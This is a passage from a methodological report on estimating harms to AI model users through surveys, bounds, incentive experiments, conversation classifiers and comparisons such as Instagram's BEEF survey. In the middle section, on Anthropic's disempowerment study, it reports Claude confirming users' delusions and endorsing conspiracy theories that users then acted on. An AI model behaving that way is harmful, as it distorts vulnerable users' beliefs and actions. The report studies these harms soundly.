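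The two groups of nurses gave their hospitals the same average ratings, although they differed in sex, race and national origin. The follow-up therefore corrected nothing in those ratings, and relying on it made the typical error more than four times as large, because it gave so much weight to a few hundred people. For the example assistant, the combined estimate is more accurate than the first survey only if nonresponse has moved the figure by more than about 0.3 points, which happens if harmed people are more than 1.2 times or less than 0.8 times as likely to answer as others. The company can't know whether this is so until it has paid for the follow-up.

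### When only 60% of the follow-up answers

An AI company will probably struggle to get answers from 91% of people who have already ignored its survey, because its users, unlike nurses, don't share a profession and may not have given it a postal address. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 answer. If harmed and unharmed people are equally likely to answer, the estimate is still 1.5%, and the margin grows to 0.9 points. If harmed people are half as likely to answer as unharmed people, the estimate falls to 0.8%, and if they are 1.5 times as likely, it rises to 2.2%.

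A 60% response rate also limits how far too high the estimate can be. Even if every harmed person in the follow-up answered, they would be only about 1.7 times as likely to answer as the others, and the estimate would be 2.4%. The response rate does not limit how far too low the estimate can be, since all the harmed people could be among the 400 who did not answer.

Analysts usually weight the 600 who answered the follow-up to represent all 1,000 nonrespondents. Stefan and Hidiroglou, in *Estimation of a Population Total Under Nonresponse Using Follow-up*, propose three ways to do this, all of which sort people into groups and treat everyone in a group as equally likely to answer. This is the missing-at-random assumption again, but it now covers only the 400 of every 1,000 nonrespondents who still have not answered.

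The follow-up should ask the harm question in the same words and, if possible, in the same format. If the first survey is a banner and the follow-up is a telephone call, a difference in harm rates could come from the change in format.

### Paying some people and not others

The company can also detect selection that usage records don't show by offering payment to a random half of the people it invites. The two halves have the same true harm rate, so if paid and unpaid respondents report rates that differ by more than chance would explain, and payment hasn't changed how people answer, then whether people respond must depend on whether they were harmed.

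Suppose the example company invites a second random 100,000 users and offers them $10. Unharmed people's response rate doubles from 3% to 6%, but harmed people's rises only from 6% to 7%. The company gets 6,015 answers, 105 of which report the harm, so the paid figure is 1.7% and the unpaid one is 3.0%. It can also work out the harm rate among people who answered only because of the money:

(105 − 90) ÷ (6,015 − 3,045) = 0.5%

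This calculation assumes that payment never puts anyone off.

If the two figures agree, the survey may still be biased, because payment might have raised everyone's chance of answering in the same proportion.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative test of this kind. In April 2020, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to a survey about work during the Covid-19 lockdown, 92% of them online. The researchers randomly assigned people in the online sample a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they took part. The researchers also had government records of earnings and employment for everyone invited, including nonrespondents, so they knew the true answers.

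| | No payment | High chance of payment (7% or 10%) | Everyone, from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part | 45.7% | 51.6% | |
| Said they had applied for unemployment benefits | 7.5% | 10.4% | |
| Had lost their employment, from records | 7.9% | about 11% | 9.1% |

Payment raised the response rate but turned an underestimate of job loss into an overestimate. Among people who took part only when they had a high chance of winning, 32% said they had become unemployed or been sent home from work, compared with 3.4% of those who took part for nothing. The two groups did not differ detectably in age, sex, immigrant status or schooling. In the high-payment group, weighting on those characteristics raised the error in the job-loss figure from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

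The test worked, but correcting the estimates was much harder. A standard method assumes that each person has a single degree of reluctance and that the pattern among respondents continues among people who never answer. Depending on the version, it estimated pre-lockdown employment at 77% or 83%, but the true figure was 57%. Dutz and colleagues traced the failure to two kinds of nonrespondents. Some saw the invitation but found the reward too small, and others never noticed the invitation. Before the lockdown, people who answered because they were paid had earned more than the unpaid volunteers, while people who answered only after a reminder had earned less. A model that separates the two kinds came much closer to the true figures for most outcomes, but it still overestimated pre-lockdown earnings by more than a third.

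The example company would make the same mistake if it assumed that everyone who still had not answered resembled the people it had persuaded with $10, and it would estimate a harm rate of 0.6%, less than half the true rate. However, the company could check its logs to see whose screen displayed the banner, whereas the Norwegian researchers had to rely on survey staff's judgement that about 40% of people never saw the email.

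Nearly half of the Norwegians answered without payment, but randomly assigned incentives can also work at response rates typical of pop-ups. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) surveyed US professors and randomly offered them a gift-card lottery, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, both or neither. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), which also surveyed researchers, two incentives and two reminders together raised the response rate from 1.9% to about 4.5%.

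A company needs to keep such an experiment running even after payment proves popular. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, offered $50 to a random 5% of its contacts and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the organisers offered the money to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. That was sensible for collecting answers, but it left only a small, brief comparison between paid and unpaid people. A company worried about fairness could pay the unpaid respondents after the survey closes, without telling them beforehand.

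### Comparing early and late answers

A simpler check needs only the date of each answer. It assumes that people who answer only after a reminder partly resemble people who never answer. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,045 respondents answer the first banner and 3.5% of them report the harm, while the other 1,045 answer after a reminder and 1.9% of them report it. If nonrespondents resemble the late group, the estimated rate falls from 3.0% to about 1.9%, which is closer to 1.5%.

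The assumption often has little support. The Norwegian survey shows that people who answer only after a reminder and people who answer only when paid can differ from early respondents in opposite directions, so people may not fall on a single scale from eager to reluctant. Inside a product, late respondents will also include many light users who had not opened the assistant earlier. Wells et al. (2024) found that early and late respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, gave different answers, but most of the differences disappeared after controlling for demographic characteristics. An AI company should therefore compare people with similar use, and count how many times each person saw the banner instead of how many days had passed. Even then, finding no difference between early and late respondents is weak evidence about users who have quit.

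### How much the answers alone can establish

If a company has no evidence about nonrespondents, it can calculate the lowest and highest rates consistent with its data. The economist Charles Manski developed these worst-case bounds. For the 100,000 people invited, the lowest rate assumes that no nonrespondent was harmed, and the highest assumes that all of them were:

lowest: 90 ÷ 100,000 = 0.09%

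highest: (90 + 96,955) ÷ 100,000 = 97%

A larger sample would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of people who did not answer. The follow-up narrows it a great deal. If all 1,000 people answer, only sampling error remains, and if 600 answer, the range runs from about 0.9% to 40%.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, applied the method to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll with a response rate of 1.4%. The usual calculation gave Donald Trump 54.4% of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumptions about nonrespondents, the result was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Assuming that between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents supported him reduced the margin to 19.7 points. Assuming that his support was between 0 and 10 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents gave 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points.

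They recommend reporting the middle of the range because this minimises the largest possible error. That is reasonable in a close election, but for the example assistant it would mean reporting that 49% of users had been harmed. The lower bound, which assumes that no one who didn't answer was harmed, is more useful. If the 90 reports are true, it is about 900 of the million users. False reports weaken this bound too, since at a false positive rate of 2% most of the 90 reports could be mistaken.

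Almost nobody believes the upper bound, so the company has to add an assumption and should state it. The odds rule derived earlier is a convenient way to do this. If harmed people are k times as likely to answer as unharmed people, the true odds of harm are the observed odds divided by k.

| Assumption about harmed people's chance of answering | True rate, when the survey gives 3.0% |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% to 97% |
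| Between a quarter of and four times other people's | 0.8% to 11% |
| Between half of and twice other people's | 1.5% to 5.7% |
| Between equal to and twice other people's | 1.5% to 3.0% |
| Equal | 3.0% |

Sampling error widens the range in the third row to between 1.2% and 6.9%. If the company has weighted the survey answers by use, it should apply the range within each group of users.

Evidence from other surveys can help choose the range. People were about 1.4 times as likely to cooperate when a survey's topic matched their lives, and vaccinated adults were about 2.2 times as likely as others to end up in the Facebook survey. Poor health can make people less likely to take part. The National Academies cite a US health survey in which people who missed one of the examinations were 59% more likely to report poor or fair health than respondents to the main survey. "Between half and twice"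 is therefore a moderate assumption for a harm survey, but it may be too narrow for harms that people are ashamed of or for people who have quit using the assistant.

We can also use the rule to test a claim. Someone who accepts the 3.0% survey result but believes that fewer than 1% of the example assistant's users were harmed must also believe that harmed users were more than three times as likely to answer as others. That specific claim is easier to argue about than a general warning that "the sample may not be representative".

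Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2019) offer a more general method for averages, risk ratios and regressions. They also show how known facts about the population narrow the range of possible values. An AI company's usage records contain many such facts.

### Bounds for trials with unequal dropout

*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) shows how to bound the distortion that unequal dropout can cause when comparing a trial's two groups. The method removes people from the group that kept more of its members until both groups have kept equal shares. It does this twice, once removing the highest scorers and once removing the lowest.

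In the earlier example of two equally harmful voices, each tried by 1,000 people, 48 of the first group's 800 respondents were harmed, compared with 24 of the second group's 776. The first group had 24 more respondents, which is 3% of its total. If all 24 of these extra respondents were harmed, removing them leaves 24 harmed people out of 776, the same as in the second group. If none were, removing them leaves 48 out of 776, or 6.2%. The second voice's effect therefore lies between zero and a reduction of 3.1 percentage points, and the true effect is zero.

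The method assumes that anyone who would stay with the second voice would also stay with the first. Its result applies only to people who would stay regardless of which voice they heard.

Lee's bounds can be much tighter than worst-case bounds because they depend on the difference in dropout between the groups, not on total dropout. Lee studied the wages of young people four years after they were randomly offered a US job-training programme, when more than 40% had no job and so no wage to compare. Worst-case bounds on the programme's effect ran from a 75% fall in wages to an 80% rise. Lee's trimming method, even after allowing for sampling error, ruled out falls of more than 3.7% and rises of more than 11.2%.

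The method leaves more doubt about the results of Zhao and colleagues' two-week AI deactivation trial than their analysis suggests. The response rate was 86% in the two-week group and 74% in the other group, so equalising the rates means removing 36 of the two-week group's 263 respondents. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing the loneliest or least lonely 36 changes the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations. The estimated fall in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations could then be anything from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.15. Measuring each person's change since the start would narrow this range, because changes usually vary less than scores do. If they varied 60% as much, the range would run from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.05.

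These are extreme cases, in which the extra people who stayed were the loneliest or the least lonely. But the one-direction assumption is also doubtful here, because higher pay kept some people in the two-week group who would have left the control group, while going without AI for two weeks may have driven out others who would have managed one day.

Recent AI experiments have produced both bounds that exclude zero and bounds that include it. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, one task had an estimated drop of 5.0 points, and removing 24% of the control group's results gave bounds of 3.3 and 7.0 on that drop. Another task had an estimated gain of 0.8, and removing 29% gave bounds from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 1.9. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) found bounds that excluded zero until the researchers allowed for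 sampling error. They could not narrow the bounds with demographic data because the crowdwork site Prolific hid those data for 86 of the 91 people who dropped out. An AI company running a trial on its own users would still have the dropouts' earlier usage records.

Some researchers replace each dropout's missing answers with their last one. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) did this in its main analysis but also reported Lee bounds, because carrying answers forward assumes that the treatment had no effect on people who quit. In a harm trial, this method would record no change for someone who left because the assistant was making them worse.

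### Limits on pursuing people

A person who closes a survey banner may be busy or may be refusing to take part. The company should offer separate "not now" and "don't ask me again" buttons, and stop asking anyone who chooses the second. Respecting refusals makes the estimate less certain, but the company can state by how much. If a tenth of the nonrespondents opt out and their harm rate is between 0% and 5%, they add at most 0.5 percentage points to the overall figure.

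Privacy is harder to protect in a follow-up because the company has to know who did not answer. An email with the subject "Are you dependent on the assistant?" could reveal a problem to anyone who shares the inbox, so the subject line should be neutral. People chosen because a conversation classifier flagged them would also learn that the company had singled them out for what they wrote. Random selection avoids this. To reach people who have closed their accounts, the company needs permission to keep their addresses for research, so it should ask while they are still users.

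Repeated questions about suicide or dependence can upset the people the company most wants to hear from, and some may have ignored earlier prompts for that reason. The company could send reminders that mention only a survey about experiences with the assistant, tell people about the sensitive questions before they start, and let them skip any. If it asks about suicide, it needs to show crisis contacts to everyone and have trained people ready to respond to anyone who reports immediate danger. Even a reminder email may tempt someone who is trying to quit, so the form should be on a separate site that doesn't require opening the assistant.

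A few answers invented for the payment are enough to distort the result of a small follow-up. If 1% of the unharmed people among the 1,000 falsely report harm, the combined estimate rises from 1.5% to 2.5%. False reports in the paid half of an incentive experiment could also be mistaken for selection. In the Norwegian data, reassuringly, 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched official records, and accuracy barely varied with the chance of payment. Researchers disagree about how payment affects accuracy in general. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) describes a theory that payment encourages more accurate answers, and warns that simple comparisons of paid and unpaid answers mix this effect with differences between the people who respond in each group. A company can include a question whose answers it can check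 against usage records, and compare the error rates of paid and unpaid respondents.

These methods don't require a large research budget. Randomly varying the number of reminders costs almost nothing. The follow-up of 1,000 people would cost $20,000 in payments, plus staff time. The experiment with $10 payments would cost about $60,000, or less with a prize draw like the Norwegian one. If the company can afford only one of the two, it should choose the follow-up, because it produces an estimate of the harm rate, whereas the payment experiment mainly shows whether there is a problem.

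It is unclear whether any AI company has published a harm survey with either design. Outsiders can't calculate even the worst-case bounds for OpenAI's pop-up survey or Anthropic's 81,000 interviews, because the main accounts of both omit the number of people who saw an invitation.

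## Checking survey results against conversations and outside surveys

A company can check its survey results against sources that don't require nonrespondents to answer the survey. A conversation classifier can label what both respondents and nonrespondents typed, and a survey of the general public can include people who quit the product or never opened it. These sources have errors too, so similar figures from the in-product survey and the classifier are reassuring only if their errors have different causes. Shame, for example, can stop a user from typing about a problem as well as from reporting it in the survey. If the figures differ, the company first has to check whether they count the same harm among the same people.

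### Counting signs of harm in conversations

The small percentages in OpenAI's October 2025 estimates for ChatGPT represent many people. With 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's size at the time, the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania would be about 560,000 people. The 0.15% with explicit signs of suicidal planning would be about 1.2 million, as would the 0.15% with signs of heightened emotional attachment. One person can show several of these signs, so adding the figures together would count some people more than once.

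The estimates describe people's apparent state and don't show that ChatGPT caused it. Some people who become manic would have done so without a chatbot. A survey question about whether the assistant harmed someone measures something different, so a survey figure of 1.5% and a classifier figure of 0.15% could both be correct.

When a condition is rare, a classifier's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, just as false reports can in a survey. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

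False positives can become a bigger problem when a company converts flagged messages into flagged users. OpenAI's published estimates for psychosis or mania are 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users. Suppose a tenth of the message flags were wrong and users sent an average of 20 messages a week. Correct flags would cluster among a few people, but nearly every mistaken flag would fall on a different user. The classifier would then wrongly flag about 0.02% of users, more than a quarter of the published 0.07%. Heavy users would receive most of the mistaken flags because they send the most messages. Phang and colleagues noted a similar bias in their own method, which could mark a long conversation as emotional because of a single message.

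OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its definitions and methods improved. If the published figure fell from 0.15% to 0.10% in a year, the company would need to run the new classifier on the old conversations before it could claim progress.

In *Who's in Charge?*, the Anthropic study that found users rated disempowering conversations highly, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure harm more directly. They analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In 0.076% of conversations, they found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality,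 for example because Claude confirmed a delusion.

They also searched for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%.

Sharma and colleagues consider these two rates probable lower bounds, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. A survey could find some of those people by asking weeks later. But false alarms push the rates up. The classifier checked for actual distortion only in conversations it had already rated as having moderate or severe potential. If 2% of all conversations were rated that way and the classifier wrongly found distortion in 1% of those, the errors alone would produce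 a rate of 0.02%, about the same as the published rate for distorted actions.

The study's validation doesn't rule this out. More than 95% of the model's ratings of potential fell within one severity level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet that standard for all but the severe cases. A cheaper model had also screened the conversations first and kept almost 90% of the relevant ones, so the published rates probably omit about a tenth of the cases that the main classifier would have found.

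An average across conversations also depends on what people use the product for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations. If that number of conversations doubled and nothing else changed, the overall rate could fall by nearly 30% without any user being better off.

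### What agreement between answers and conversations can show

Phang and colleagues linked answers from OpenAI's pop-up survey to the respondents' conversations. They compared the two for only about 400 people, roughly a tenth of respondents, because they included only users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend generally triggered the classifiers for broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence, more often than other respondents. They also expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to ChatGPT in a larger share of their conversations.

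This makes it less likely that people clicked at random or that the classifiers were picking up noise. The test was useful because OpenAI had otherwise checked the classifiers against only a small set of internal examples. But considering ChatGPT a friend isn't a harm in itself, and the comparison can't show how many nonrespondents felt the same way.

A classifier can agree well with respondents' answers even when the survey's estimate is wrong. Suppose again that the company invites 100,000 users of the example assistant, that 1.5% of them have been harmed, and that 6% of harmed people and 3% of unharmed people answer. The survey's estimate is then 3.0%, twice the true rate. If the classifier flags 40% of harmed users and 1% of unharmed ones, it flags 36 of the 90 respondents who report the harm and about 30 of the other 2,955, so it agrees well with their answers. It would agree just as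 well if harmed people had been half as likely to answer as others and the estimate had been 0.8%.

The company can learn more by running the classifier on everyone it invited. It would flag 1.6% of them but 2.2% of the respondents. People with signs of harm were therefore more likely to answer, and the survey figure is probably too high. The company can also estimate the true rate. The survey answers show how often the classifier flags harmed and unharmed people, which are the two error rates that the correction for false reports requires:

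(1.585% − 1%) ÷ (40% − 1%) = 1.5%

Unlike ordinary weighting, this calculation still works when the harm itself affects who answers. But it assumes that harmed people who ignore the survey are as likely to type something revealing as harmed people who answer it, and reserved people may neither answer the survey nor type anything revealing. If the classifier flagged only 20% of the harmed nonrespondents, the estimate would fall to 0.8%.

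The estimate also has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, mostly because the false positive rate comes from only about 30 flagged people. A larger survey would reduce this margin by measuring the classifier's error rates more precisely. But false reports in the survey would invalidate the calculation, because the company would be measuring those error rates on the wrong people.

OpenAI seems to have the data for such a comparison, since it ran its classifiers on both groups it surveyed. Some users who ignored the pop-up might object to the company studying their conversations instead, so OpenAI should at least publish only totals.

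### Giving outside researchers access

Usually only the company can make these checks. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations: a Stanford lab that studies language technologies, an Oxford lab that studies human information processing, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without seeing any of them. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and Anthropic gave the researchers totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude, but had no other say in the findings.

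The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, often for legal or financial guidance. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. The result on consequential tasks suggests that bad advice could do real damage, but it doesn't show how often it did.

The pilot also had coverage gaps. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. METR's sample from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, so it missed programmers who guard their privacy. Anthropic's user surveys have also focused on personal accounts, so both sources could understate loss of skill at work, in which case agreement between them would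 be misleading.

Question wording matters for a classifier as well. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when the conversation was ordinary, so it advises researchers to offer a "nothing notable" option. To measure how common something is, Anthropic advises using fixed categories and strongly recommends against using the sizes of automatically formed groups. The descriptions of these groups tend to exaggerate, so agreeing with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy", and a second run on the same data would form different groups.

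Outside researchers have trouble catching such mistakes because they can't read the conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But people use chatbots more casually there, and some questions that had worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all results from one Oxford question because it suspected poor wording had distorted them.

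Privacy rules can also hide rare harms. Anthropic merges or drops groups that contain too few people or conversations. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, 250,000 conversations would include about 45 with signs of distorted actions. If Claude described those in several different ways, they might end up in groups too small to publish. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group size substantially, which will protect users' privacy better but make rare harms more likely to be hidden.

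### Asking people who don't use the product

A classifier can't reach people who avoid AI, and their views matter if Anthropic wants to know how the public sees AI's risks. The Anthropic Public Record, the company's survey of 51,993 Americans, includes such people. Anthropic (2026) reports that YouGov drew the respondents, aged 16 and over, from its opt-in online panel in November and December 2025, with quotas for age, gender, education and race within each state. The published margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 27,000 people. It doesn't account for the possibility that people who join online panels feel differently about technology from neighbours of the same age and education.

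Overall, 56% of respondents were worried about cognitive dependency, in which AI leaves people unable to think for themselves. The figure was 46% among people who use AI at work every day and 62% among those who never use it at work. A survey of only the daily users would have understated public concern by 10 points. Worry may lead people to avoid AI, or using AI may make people less worried, and a single survey can't show which.

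Worry is also a poor guide to dependence. Anthropic asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of the worried group expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. That works out to roughly 11% of all respondents who were worried and expected significant disruption, and 15% who expected it but weren't worried. A company that looked for dependence by asking about worry would therefore miss more than half of the people who expect significant disruption. Some of them may use AI for their job, and struggling without a useful tool isn't always a harm.

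The 56% is far higher than the 16% of Claude users who raised cognitive atrophy in Anthropic's 81,000 interviews, although Anthropic collected both sets of answers at about the same time.

| | Public Record | Claude interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | US residents on an online panel | Claude users in 159 countries |
| How they answered | Flagged and rated harms from a list of 20 | Described their concerns in their own words |
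| Who counted as concerned | Anyone at least "somewhat worried" | Anyone who raised the subject |
| Loss of independent thinking | 56% (46% of daily work users) | 16% |
| Jobs | 64% (54% of daily work users) | 22% |

Differences in AI use can explain perhaps 10 of the 40 points, because the figure drops to 46% among people who use AI at work every day. The other 30 points could come from the country, the form of the question, or differences between the Claude users who gave interviews and other frequent AI users.

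Judging by the figures for jobs, the form of the question seems to matter a great deal. Among daily work users, the share worried about jobs was about 2.5 times as high in the list as in the interviews, and the share worried about losing independent thinking was 2.9 times as high. Lists usually produce higher figures than open questions, and this one counted even mild worries. But Americans may also worry more about AI in general than other people do, which would raise both figures.

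Anthropic could separate these explanations fairly easily. It could calculate the share of American interviewees who raised each concern, which would remove the effect of country. It could then measure the effect of the question's form by giving the list to a random half of a new sample of American Claude users and the open question to the other half.

### Why a random sample of the public would be a better benchmark

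A probability-based survey of the public, like the Axios-Ipsos vaccination survey, would be a stronger check than the Public Record, because nobody could enter the sample by signing up to a panel. Researchers don't seem to have published such a survey about harms from AI assistants. The closest evidence is about how people use AI. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites nationally representative surveys in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. An estimated 8% of UK adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. A survey called "nationally representative" may not have drawn people at random, since Anthropic also uses the term for its weighted opt-in sample.

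Definitions can affect survey results more than sampling does. In surveys of American teenagers cited in the same paper, 13% said they used generative AI for emotional support, but 52% said they regularly used AI for companionship. A company has to copy a benchmark's question word for word before comparing its results with the benchmark's.

Even a very good public survey would give only a rough estimate of how often one product causes a rare harm. If a tenth of 5,000 randomly chosen adults used the example assistant, the survey would include 500 users, of whom seven or eight had experienced the harm. The estimated rate would be 1.5%, plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. The survey would be more useful for checking who answers the company's pop-up. For example, if 20% of the assistant's users in the public survey had used it for companionship, but 35% of the pop-up's respondents had, the company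 would know that those users are more likely to answer its pop-up.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Instagram's 2021 user survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), shows how a company's survey results can diverge from its internal measure, and what can happen when the results become public. Instagram (2024), a set of internal slides that became public as a court exhibit, describes the survey's design. Instagram surveyed a random sample of users in June and July and asked each about five issues, chosen at random from a list of 22. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* puts the number of responses at 270,000.

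People could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". According to documentation for an older Meta survey with the same choices, the middle option reduces over-reporting. Without it, people who had a bad experience a month ago might say it happened this week because they want to mention it. An AI company could use the same answer choices for a monthly harm question.

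Instagram also surveyed a holdout group of users who had not received its recent wellbeing changes. Users who had received the changes were less likely to report seeing disturbing violent images. Many of the survey's errors probably affected both groups equally, so this comparison is more trustworthy than either group's rate.

51.6% of respondents reported at least one issue in the previous seven days. This figure is hard to interpret because the 22 issues included app crashes and too many advertisements as well as bullying and self-harm. It also depends on how many issues people were asked about. If the issues were independent of one another, asking everyone about all 22 would have raised the figure to about 96%. The same people probably have several problems, so the actual increase would be smaller. An AI company that publishes the share of users with "any harm" will face the same difficulty.

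Another weakness of the slides' results by age is that the rates of issues within each age group are presumably too low. The survey asked people who reported no issues their age straight away, but asked those who reported one a series of follow-up questions first. Only 67.5% of respondents reached the age question, and people with an issue were presumably more likely to quit before it.

An error in a denominator had a larger effect. In October 2021, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, emailed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past week. Béjar explains in his notes to *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023) that company researchers had given him an unadjusted figure, which covered only teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience.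 According to the slides, 54.1% of the age group had done so, which makes the share of the whole group 13.2% (54.1% of 24.4%). This matches the 13% that Taipei Times (2023) reported when Béjar testified to the US Senate.

Béjar complained mainly about the gap between the survey and Meta's own measure of harm. Meta also calls its measure "prevalence", but it is the share of views that show content breaking the company's rules, not the share of people who had a bad experience. The two can differ greatly even if everyone agrees on what is harmful. If one view in 2,000 shows a prohibited post, Meta's prevalence is 0.05%. But if each user sees 2,000 posts a week and the prohibited posts are spread at random, 63% of users see at least one in a given week.

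People also disagree with the rules about what is harmful. Béjar described a comment on his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars that told her to "get back to the kitchen". It upset her but was far from breaking any rule. He estimated that only 1% of users with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram took down the content in 2% of the reported cases. An AI company that counted only complaints, or only answers that broke its model's guidelines, could miss harm in the same way.

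Meta has since questioned what such surveys can show. Fortune (2023) quoted a Meta statement that described user perception surveys as "one part" of the company's work to keep young people safe. Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026) reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition. Nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had told Meta that they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images. In Devdiscourse's version of the story, a Meta spokesman pointed out that the figure came from a survey, not a review of posts. However, a reviewer can't tell from a post whether the person who saw it wanted to.

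Mosseri's objection has some merit, but only large survey errors could explain away the 13% figure for unwanted advances. If 2% of teenagers who had received no advance said that they had, and everyone else answered correctly, the true rate would be about 11%. If teenagers who had received an advance were twice as likely to take part in the survey as others, the true rate would be about 7%. Errors of the same size could double the figure for a harm that affects 1.5% of an AI assistant's users, so AI companies would have more reason than Meta to doubt their surveys.

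They would also have similar reasons to keep the results private. Mosseri said in his deposition that Meta doesn't generally share survey results. At a trial in California in August 2026, a lawyer for four states asked him about staff messages on a presentation about problematic content that teenagers see. According to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), staff wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised them to limit the data he would see because of his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he was unaware of the exchange, and he objected to lawyers and reporters taking small pieces out of much larger documents.

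Meta had itself published a figure without the context needed to understand it. When Instagram introduced break reminders for teenagers, Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of the people who used them kept them on. An internal document at the trial showed that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used them, and Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed that figure.

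## Ranking the errors and reporting them

An error budget estimates how far each error would move a survey's published figure, so that a company can decide which errors to fix first. The table applies the formulas from earlier sections to the example assistant, whose true rate of harm is 1.5% a month.

| Error, taken alone | Published figure | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting by session, with a 1% chance each time | 3.8% | +2.3 points |
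| 2% of unharmed users report harm and 20% of harmed users hide it | 3.2% | +1.7 points |
| Harmed people are twice as likely to answer | 3.0% | +1.5 points |
| Sampling error with 3,000 answers | 1.1% to 1.9% | 0.4 points either way |
| Leaving out mobile users | 1.2% | −0.3 points |

Real surveys usually have several errors, and these compound. Suppose the true rate of a harm is 1.5%, but the company prompts by session, so 3.8% of the people it reaches have experienced the harm. If those people are twice as likely to answer as the others, they make up 7.3% of respondents. False reports and hidden harm then bring the published figure to 7.7%, more than five times the true rate. Adding each error's separate effect to the true rate would give only 6.9%, because that method ignores that the second and third errors act on a sample the first has already distorted.

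Fixing one error in this combined survey has a different effect than the table suggests. Drawing accounts first would lower the figure from 7.7% to 4.3%, and making harmed and unharmed people equally likely to answer would lower it to 5.0%. A perfect question would lower it only to 7.3%, even though a poor question is the second-largest error on its own. Because so many respondents were harmed, those who hide the harm lower the figure by 1.5 points, offsetting most of the 1.9 points that false reports add.

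### How the inputs change the ranking

The budget contains several guesses, and changing one can reorder the ranking. If 5% of unharmed users report harm instead of 2%, the published figure is 6.1% and the question's error becomes the largest by far. If only 0.3% do, false reports and hidden harm cancel almost exactly, and the question's error becomes the smallest in the table. A company that has never measured its false positive rate therefore doesn't know where the question's error ranks.

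The sizes of the other errors also depend on their inputs. Nonresponse error would match the error from session prompting if harmed people were 2.6 times as likely to answer as others. With 300 answers instead of 3,000, the sampling margin would be 1.4 points, nearly as large as the nonresponse error.

The company can calculate the error from session prompting instead of guessing it, and can remove it with weights, so the largest error in the table is probably the easiest to fix. The company can't look up how shame or anger affects who answers, so it should enter a range for that effect instead of a single number. If harmed people are between half and twice as likely to answer as others, the published figure could range from 0.8% to 3.0%. If the false positive rate is between 0.3% and 5%, the figure could range from 1.5% to 6.1%. Given those ranges, the company should test its question before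 it collects more answers. Raising the number of answers from 3,000 to 12,000 would only cut the sampling margin from 0.4 points to 0.2.

### Levels, trends and comparisons

The ranking also depends on the type of conclusion the company wants to draw. The next table shows the three largest errors for an estimate of the level of harm, for a trend in which harm doubles among both light and heavy users, and for a comparison of the two groups.

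| Error | Level | Trend | Light and heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the truth) | 1.5% | 1.5% to 3.0% | 1% and 6% |
| Prompting by session | 3.8% | 3.8% to 7.6% | 1% and 6% |
| Harmed people twice as likely to answer | 3.0% | 3.0% to 5.8% | 2.0% and 11.3% |
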